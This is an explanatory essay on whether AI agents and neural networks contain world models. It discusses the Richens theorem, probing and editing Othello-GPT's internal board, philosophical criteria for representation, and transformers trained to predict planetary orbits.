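The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states and at least two actions, and each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives goals rather than rewards. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. Goals can form a sequence, and the depth n is the number of goals in it. An either-or goal lets the agent succeed by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine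 or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable probability

If the best agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

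|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof relies on a kind of bet. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability P, which an analyst doesn't know. The analyst can only set goals and watch what the agent does. The goal is to press the button ten times, returning to it after each press, and have the lamp light either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to commit to one of these results with its first move. It can't influence the lamp, so it should choose the more probable result. If P is 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

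| r | At most r lights | More than r lights | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | More than 3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 5 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | At most 6 |

The choice flips between r = 4 and r = 5, so the analyst estimates P as 5/10. An optimal agent's choice would flip at the same point for any P between about 0.45 and 0.55, and more presses would narrow this range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the less probable result only if it is at least nine-tenths as probable as the other. Since 0.38 is about six-tenths of 0.62, this agent's choice also flips between r = 4 and r = 5.

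For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, at a goal depth of n = 11. At n = 101 it is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has a bound of 0.07 if its guarantee extends to goals of depth 901. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so a very competent agent may behave as if a one-in-a-hundred accident never happened.

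The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If button A lights the lamp with probability 0.9 and button B with probability 0.2, it will press A, and it would do the same if A's probability were 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic policy places no useful limit on any transition probability. Longer goals reveal more because repeating an action turns a probability into a count, which the analyst can compare with different values of r.

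Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving agents increasing amounts of experience from random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth at which an agent did well on average. Average competence therefore seems to be enough for the method to work in a small environment, but this doesn't show that it would work in a more complex one, such as a kitchen.

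Like the table of probabilities for the dog and the sheep, the recovered model may not show what depends on what. It doesn't in general determine causal relations between things that change at the same moment, such as a lamp and a buzzer that come on together. An agent could reach every goal involving the lamp and buzzer without knowing which sets off the other, but it would need to know this if someone removed the lamp. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

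### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise it could toss a coin at every either-or goal and reveal nothing. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 visits to the state in question, the new bound is about 0.08. Cifuentes also shows that either-or goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the earlier proof used goals with a huge number.

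Cifuentes's extension to hidden states allows environments in which every state looks the same, so the agent can never tell which state it is in. It can still perform optimally on the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first action, since it will eventually press the button ten times. All the information about P is in that first choice. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

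An agent that can't tell any states apart could hardly have learned P from experience, so someone would have had to build the right first choices into it. The theorem therefore establishes what a competent policy contains, but not how the information got there. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, such an agent could be optimal without any information about P. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

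### Information for an analyst or for the agent

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with the claim that every good regulator is a model. Conant and Ashby's regulator can make the same response in every state, and a doorstop satisfies the later version of the claim. Neither could pass the lamp test, which requires different choices for different goals. Under the theorem, an observer must still specify the states, actions and goals, but the agent's choices then determine the probabilities to within the bound, so the observer can't interpret the same policy equally well as encoding P = 0.9. This makes the theorem much more informative than the claim that an observer can attribute a model to any regulator.

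It doesn't follow that the agent represents its world. Imagine a programmer who knows the probability of each of the 2,000 possible transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For each transition, the programmer works out the best first move for ten values of r, writes the 20,000 moves in a list, adds directions for getting from any state to any other, and deletes the probabilities. An agent that follows this list does as well as possible at all the goals in the lamp test, and an analyst can recover every probability to within about 0.05.

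The list agent looks up one move when it receives a goal, and never uses those probabilities. The analyst can find P by comparing ten entries and seeing where the listed move changes, but the agent never makes that comparison. In Shea's terms, the relation between the entries matches something in the world, but the agent doesn't exploit the match. Each entry might still have its own content, since the programmer chose it because one result was more probable than the other. The agent would then have thousands of separate instructions with narrow contents, but no model it could consult about a new problem.

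Someone could object that a truly general agent could not be a list. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a list that covered all of them would soon exceed any physical memory. A network of limited size has to use the same information for many goals, and storing transition probabilities would be a compact way to do it. This is a good reason to expect inner models in very general agents, but it depends on memory limits and goes beyond the theorem, whose proof requires success at only a small set of goals. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or knows anything in a deeper sense.

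The theorem also applies only to agents whose models are roughly accurate. It assumes that the agent succeeds in its actual environment, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the real ones. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs would fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent acts well by the standards of its own model, whatever the world is like. Their method then recovers that model, including any serious mistakes. But the variant assumes from the start that the agent has a model, which the main theorem proves.

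Explicit models may also become harder to distinguish from models implied by a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that one joint distribution over actions and future observations can yield both a policy and a forecast of what an action will do. A single network could learn that distribution and supply either on request. Accurate forecasts from such a network would not show whether its actions depended on them.

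Changing the agent's internal state would help to answer this. Suppose an experimenter finds a state that seems to encode a probability of 0.5 for the lamp, and changes it to 0.8. If the agent uses this estimate, its choices in the lamp test should flip at 8, and it should become more willing to take any route that depends on the lamp lighting. In the list agent, changing one entry alters only the response to one goal. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to a changed internal state amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning has less force when researchers measure how the behaviour changes instead of assuming that it will change coherently.

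## A network that learned a board game from lists of moves

Researchers have run this kind of test on Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It doesn't pursue goals, so it isn't an agent, but it is well suited to testing for an inner model. Nobody built a board into it or showed it one, and a simple program can work out the true position after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore compare the network's internal state with the true position, alter that state, and see whether the predictions change as they should.

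### Legal moves from lists alone

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", gives the squares where the players put their discs but leaves out the changes of colour.

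In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million such lists. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to learn. The network received each of the 60 playable squares as a separate word, with no information about which squares were neighbours, and its only task was to predict the next word. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

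The network is very unlikely to have achieved this result by memorising games. Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained another network on the rest. It still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Beckmann and Queloz compare the network to a crow that calls out moves during a game and nearly always picks legal ones. A listener would want to check the crow's perch for signs that it was keeping track of the board.

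### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can do some computation itself. The table gives the probes' error rates, in percent, at the best layer of each network.

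| Network | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Untrained (the control) | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The control matters because even an untrained network's activations contain information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe might compute the board from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the nonlinear result. The same kind of probe recovered little from the untrained network, which counts against the worry. But training might have arranged the moves in a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute, without the network fully computing the board itself.

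In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Its error rate fell to 0.4% at the best layer, compared with about 25% when the labels were black and white.

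A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let *owner* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *turn* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = owner × turn

A network can store ownership and turn in a simple form even though a linear probe can't read the discs' colours from them. To do so, the probe would need a weighted sum, a × owner + b × turn + c, that is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. For black discs, owner and turn are both +1 or both −1, and adding the sums for those two cases gives 2c, so c would have to be positive. For white discs, owner and turn have opposite signs, and adding the sums for their two cases also gives 2c, so c would have to be negative. No such sum exists, because c can't be both.

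In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Changing the board inside the network

Probing a network, like decoding a rat's place cells, can reveal information that the system never uses. To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues ran it on part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for that square.

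Suppose the player about to move owns C4, the opponent owns D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. F4 is a legal move because it traps D4 and E4. If an experimenter changes E4 to the player's colour inside the network, F4 no longer traps anything in that row. A network that uses its board should then stop predicting F4, unless another line makes it legal, even though the list of moves hasn't changed.

The predictions followed the altered board. Li and colleagues compared them with the moves that would be legal on that board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. In 1,000 cases, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Those positions can't have appeared in its training, so the network must be able to combine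 the states of individual squares in new ways.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

Later layers sometimes undid an edit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after the edited one restored the original disc, and the change lasted only because they repeated it at later layers. One would expect this if several layers help compute the board from the moves.

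### Many local rules

A person who follows a game from a list of moves keeps a board in mind and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. The board after a given move is complete only in the later layers, so the network has few layers left in which to use it to compute the board after a later move.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim research report from 2024, presents evidence that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns,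 and single neurons in three of the layers identify about three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To test whether these neurons mattered, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones tied to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore behave roughly as the trees predict, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

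The network doesn't always compute the complete board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

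Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that we should expect such patchworks, because training usually finds local solutions first and does little to replace them with a single general one once the predictions are good enough. This is evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the trapping rule as a person knows it, as one rule for the whole board. The patchwork is still compatible with the model representing the board, since many of the local rules work out the state of a square or use those states to find a legal move.

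### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, has turned the difference between finding information and using it into a general test. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations h represents a property Z of the input:

- **Information:** h carries information about Z.
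- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** h can be wrong about Z.

A successful probe establishes Information. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that h carries a good deal of information.

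To test Use, an experimenter removes the information about Z from h, leaves the rest of h unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing only that information is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding imagines a language model that has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". A researcher who tries to erase the information about singular and plural might also damage the model's analysis of the sentence, so a wrong verb would not show that the model had been using the information about singular and plural.

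Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite experiment. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the activation towards "noun" corrects the classification, that is evidence that the model had misrepresented the word.

Othello-GPT clearly meets the criterion of Information, and the edits are strong evidence of Use. The edits seem to have left the rest of the board mostly intact, since stray changes elsewhere would often have produced other wrong moves. The evidence for Misrepresentation is weaker. Stronger evidence would require collecting the rare games in which the network predicts an illegal move, checking whether the probe shows a wrong disc, and seeing whether correcting the disc corrects the prediction. The rule about A4 provides a smaller example of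 misrepresentation, because the network's state for B4 can be wrong in one layer and right a few layers later.

Calling that state "wrong" assumes that it is about B4. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that testing what information a state carries and how the network uses it doesn't provide a standard for calling the state wrong. That standard has to come from a theory of content, such as teleosemantics.

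### A board, a game or a pattern in lists

The labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" came from the researchers, just as "dog" and "sheep" did in the example of the dim shape. A program produced the lists of moves for the random games, so there was no physical board for the network's state to be about. The lists would also be the same if every disc had the opposite colour.

The network's states fit a board rotated 180 degrees as well as they fit the original, just as the rat's chain of four places matched the yard in both directions. The rotation swaps C5 with F4 and D6 with E3, and it changes every legal game into another legal game. The state for C5 differs from the state for F4 because it responds to the word "C5", but nothing in the training ties that word to one side of a table rather than the other.

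A better candidate is the abstract state of the game, which determines the moves that are legal now and later. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines each game in a family by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the board. The same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules, so a network that tracks the board must have picked up something about the rules as well.

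A sceptic can answer that the rules are themselves patterns in the lists, and that "the board" is a convenient name for those patterns. For a game like this, the sceptic is partly right, because one could define the state of a list as the full set of its legal continuations. No experiment on the network would then separate the game's state from a pattern in lists. Experiments can still show how much of the pattern the network tracks. Predicting only the next move often doesn't require the full board, because many discs don't affect which moves are legal at that moment.

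Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that Othello-GPT encodes discs that don't affect the next move, but less accurately than those that do. They traced this difference to how the network learns. When a disc affects the next move, correcting errors in predicting that move directly improves the network's encoding of the disc. The encoding of discs that don't matter yet improves indirectly, in two ways. Later predictions can use states computed earlier in the list, and the network uses the same weights at every point in the list, so what it learns where a disc matters also applies where it doesn't. This may also explain why other researchers found the network's encoding of the board fragile when different board positions share the same legal moves.

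On a teleosemantic view, we would expect this unevenness, because training selected the states for their contribution to predicting moves. The network trained on championship games also fits this view. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state affected the top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as they do to an expert looking for a good move.

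### The octopus on the telegraph

Ordinary language also has words for things outside games, such as coconuts and capital cities. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what such words mean. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may sound sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with the fruit. Bender and Koller thought text-only language models are in the same position.

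Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal to the theory that names refer through a chain of earlier uses. People can refer to a historical figure they know almost nothing about, or are badly mistaken about, and a language model's words might refer through the same chains, though perhaps only with meaning borrowed from people. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning depends on a concept's role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without a clear object to point at, and text contains plenty of evidence about such roles. However, it is unclear whether statistical links between words amount to the inferences that give a concept its role.

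Like the octopus, Othello-GPT learned only from sequences of signals, and it recovered a hidden structure behind them. Learning from form therefore doesn't limit a system to the surface of the sequence. But Othello is a favourable example, because there is little more to the game than its abstract state and the rules for changing it. A coconut is more than its place in a structure, and an octopus that worked out every relation between "coconut", "palm" and "husk" might still not know which things on the island those words refer to.

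### When a match with the world gives content

Internal states that match the structure of the world may not be enough to close this gap. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations in several language models. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding that these models represent colours. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models may only be matching the statistics of colour words.

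Like Shea, Williams requires the system to exploit the match. The system must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and the match must help explain the system's success.

Sensitivity to relations needs its own evidence. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a transformer's attention heads provide it, because they compute how activations relate to one another. The edits to Othello-GPT are less direct evidence, since they changed the state of one square at a time and did not change the relations between squares. Its pattern neurons may provide the missing evidence. A neuron that marks G1 as legal when F1 is "yours" and E1 is "mine" depends on those squares lying in a line. If so, the structure the network uses is in its connections, as in the rat with four groups of cells.

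Success is harder to judge because it depends on the task. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it, a language model that still named Warsaw would fail at the task of naming the capital but succeed at the task of predicting what people write. Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it has. Initial training on text, called pretraining, rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Some models then get further training in which people rate their answers for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer's truth can help explain why the model gives it.

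This doesn't rule out content about the world in a network that has only been pretrained. Such a network might track the real capitals as a step towards predicting text, even when it has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. Similarly, an Othello network's inner state can include facts about the board that its predictions don't reflect. If the players at one club never took the A1 corner, a network trained on their games should give A1 almost no probability, but it might still correctly track the discs that make the move legal.

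Williams proposes an experiment to find out what a language model relies on, using word pairs whose statistics in text differ from the facts. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". An experimenter could shift the model's internal states toward the true relations between countries and capitals, or toward the word statistics, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pretrained model and more accurate answers for a model trained on ratings.

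Nobody has run the complete experiment. Yida Chen and colleagues came close in 2023, when they shifted two models' internal states for cities away from the cities' true locations. The models then got worse at identifying which country a city was in. As Williams notes, this measured whether the answers of models trained only to predict text were true, but didn't test the rival possibility that the internal states match word statistics.

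Othello-GPT can't settle the issue for language models, because the two standards coincide in its training games. Each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so a move was probable exactly when it was legal.

### Several theories at once

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a broader case. They argue that language models satisfy conditions from several rival theories of representation:

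- their internal states carry information about the world;
- those states help cause their outputs;
- the states support familiar patterns of reasoning;
- the structure of the states mirrors what they represent;
- a process of selection produced the states.

They use Othello-GPT's probes to illustrate information and studies of colour and direction to illustrate structure, and they treat training as the process of selection. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

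The strategy is attractive because it doesn't depend on choosing the right theory. However, the evidence comes from different networks, so it doesn't show that any single state meets all the conditions. Training does select a language model's states, which gives them functions, but it doesn't follow that those functions concern the world outside text. Millière and Buckner agree that predicting the next word doesn't, on the face of it, look like the right kind of selection to give states functions of that kind.

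They are more confident about Othello-GPT, which they consider a paradigm case of a world model in a minimal sense, meaning a structure that matches the network's environment and on which its success depends. They doubt that it meets two stronger standards. Its patchwork of rules suggests that it has no single, consistent account of the game, and there is no evidence that it uses its internal board to try out future moves, as MuZero does with its learned model.

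### "Representation learning" as an engineer's term

Some of the confidence about networks may come from engineers' looser use of "representation". *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) gives a standard definition of *representation learning* as finding transformations of data that make useful information easier to extract. This definition doesn't require any state to be true or false. Landau and Keren observe that as models become more capable, the use of this vocabulary sometimes leads to claims about mental representation.

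Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that when scientists apply a general-purpose network, designed with little theory, to data, the network falls short of representing the phenomenon they are studying. On more demanding accounts of representation, someone has to interpret the model by linking it to its target, and that step is missing. On more relaxed accounts, people only need to be able to use the model to draw conclusions about the target, but then the notion of representation risks becoming trivial. Kieval suggests that building theoretical assumptions into a network's design can supply part of what is missing.

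This concerns what a network represents *for scientists*, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT concern what its states do inside the network. A street map in a drawer can represent a city for its owner without doing anything there. Still, the warning applies to both questions, because the name of the engineering method isn't evidence about either. The two questions can have very different answers. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) argues that a language model, taken as a scientific model, represents a class of appropriate texts defined by its makers, rather than the world or the structure of language.

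### Images, feedback and action

Leading models now learn from images, feedback on their answers and the results of their own actions as well as from text, so conclusions about text-only networks apply to them only in part. Harding's tests apply to these models as they do to Othello-GPT, but the standard of success is different. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that feedback from people can give a model's states the function of tracking facts about the world. They also conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because the function depends on what the training selects for. For example, a model could learn to match pictures with captions even if nothing in its training depended on whether the pictures were accurate.

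Human feedback is limited too, because it favours the truth only as far as the raters know it. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". The results of an action don't depend on anyone's opinion. A robot that goes to fetch a sponge from the kitchen will come back without one if the sponge isn't there, even if everyone who trained it believed it was.

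## A network that predicts orbits: prediction and understanding

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict where Mars would be, but he couldn't derive the ellipse from more basic principles. Isaac Newton later derived it from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to cannonballs. A neural network trained to predict the positions of planets might learn something like Newton's laws, something like Kepler's ellipses, or neither, and we may not be able to tell which from its predictions alone.

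### Good predictions, bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions once a week or once every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so an orbit became a sequence of symbols. The 109-million-parameter network learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

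To find out whether Newtonian mechanics lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues gave the network a second task. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a star and a planet is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further, to give the force on each planet in our own solar system, and they supplied 1% of the true values as examples. A network that already kept track of distances and directions should need few examples to fill in the rest, but its answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues also tried a very simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses and based each answer on the two most similar examples. It predicted the forces well, so the examples were not too few for the task.

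In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they looked for the law the network's answers followed. They used symbolic regression (an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers) on five samples of the answers, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
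| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the search used the simple method's answers instead, it found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. It may be more accurate to say the network has no force law. Symbolic regression returns its best short formula even when the numbers don't follow one, and with messy numbers the best formula will change from sample to sample.

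A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no predictor could learn that mass from the path. The force is proportional to that mass, so the test might seem unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses from the same range, whose paths carry information about both masses. For that network, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

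### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the masses, positions and velocities in a solar system. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others when the examples are consistent with more than one.

Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions, and the symbols L and R each move the walker one place left or right. The sequences R and RRL both end at the second position. A tester labels each position 0 or 1 by coin toss, then fine-tunes a network on some sequences, each labelled by where it ends. If the network learns that RRL has the label 1, it should give R the same label. Because the labels are random, we would expect this only if the network already groups sequences by where they end.

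The tester repeats this with 100 sets of labels and calculates two scores. The first, for respecting the state, is high if sequences that end in the same place get the same answer. The second, for distinguishing the state, is high if sequences that end in different places tend to get different answers. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 1 would score high on the first without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues scaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

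| Transformer | Legal top predictions | Respecting the state | Distinguishing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, without pretraining | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict legal Othello moves made the network no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. This may be because predicting the next move often doesn't require the full board. The network scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for other pairs.

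For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the quantities in Newton's theory. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a learner that had access to those quantities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

The earlier evidence that Othello-GPT uses an inner board still stands, because a network can use a board to choose moves even if the board isn't what it generalises from most readily. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their Othello transformer to identify which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't first been trained to predict moves, so pretraining had evidently left it with useful information about the discs.

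### From Kepler to Newton with a shorter window

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The best linear probe for a planet's coordinates reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate locations, a network can't compute r, let alone 1/r². But this network predicts positions very accurately, so it probably has better information about location than a linear probe can find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a nonlinear form.

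Liu and colleagues then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but now small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the networks much more robust to their own errors. Yet a network given 100 past positions still didn't encode the force precisely. Its activations encoded the size, shape and direction of the ellipse instead. When they cut the window to two positions, the network encoded the force rather than the ellipse.

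| Positions the network can see | R² of the best probe for force | R² of the best probe for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

A short calculation suggests why the window matters. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

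The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2 and units that make the acceleration 1, a planet might move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. For a network that sees only two positions, calculating this bend from the planet's current position is probably the simplest way to predict the next position.

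The same equation makes the probe's success less impressive, because the acceleration is a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe could find it in any layer that kept the two input positions and the predicted one. But the long-window network predicts the same positions, and the probe recovered the force less precisely from it. The shorter window therefore seems to have changed what the network keeps in a form that a linear probe can read.

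These results count against any claim that transformers can't infer forces from orbits. Pablo Lemos and others had recovered the law of gravitation from a different kind of network in 2023, as Vafa and colleagues already knew, but that network's design included Newton's laws of motion. Liu and colleagues built in much less, though their choice of a window of two also drew on Newtonian mechanics.

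Liu and colleagues' evidence for the force comes from probes. They did not run the tests that the first network failed, which were fine-tuning on a few forces and recovering a formula from the network's answers. Their simulated star always has the same mass, so the planet's acceleration depends only on its position. The stars in Vafa's data range from half to five times the sun's mass, and a path through the same two positions then bends more sharply around a heavier star. A network would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass.

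### Predicting, representing and understanding

The more accurate of the two networks in Liu's table has the less Newtonian representation. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the long window. Training a network to predict better therefore won't always lead it to represent the mechanism that produced its data.

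A network can also represent the force without understanding the orbit, because understanding, by the working definition, includes being able to answer what-if questions. If a passing body gave the planet a sudden push, the short-window network would have all the information it needs as soon as both of its input positions came from after the push. The long-window network's input would still include dozens of positions from the old orbit, and if it fits one ellipse to all of them, its predictions would be wrong. This would be a good test of whether the two networks work as the probes suggest. Even if the short-window network passed, it couldn't predict what would happen around a heavier star, since all its data comes from orbits around a star of one mass.

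Some engineers treat prediction mainly as a means to understanding. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that a model of the physical world should first identify what is happening and why, then test and refine that understanding by predicting what would happen under different conditions. By this standard, the first orbit network's accuracy justifies testing it further, but it predicts forces poorly, which is a reason to doubt its grasp of the mechanism.

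### Freeborn's four conditions

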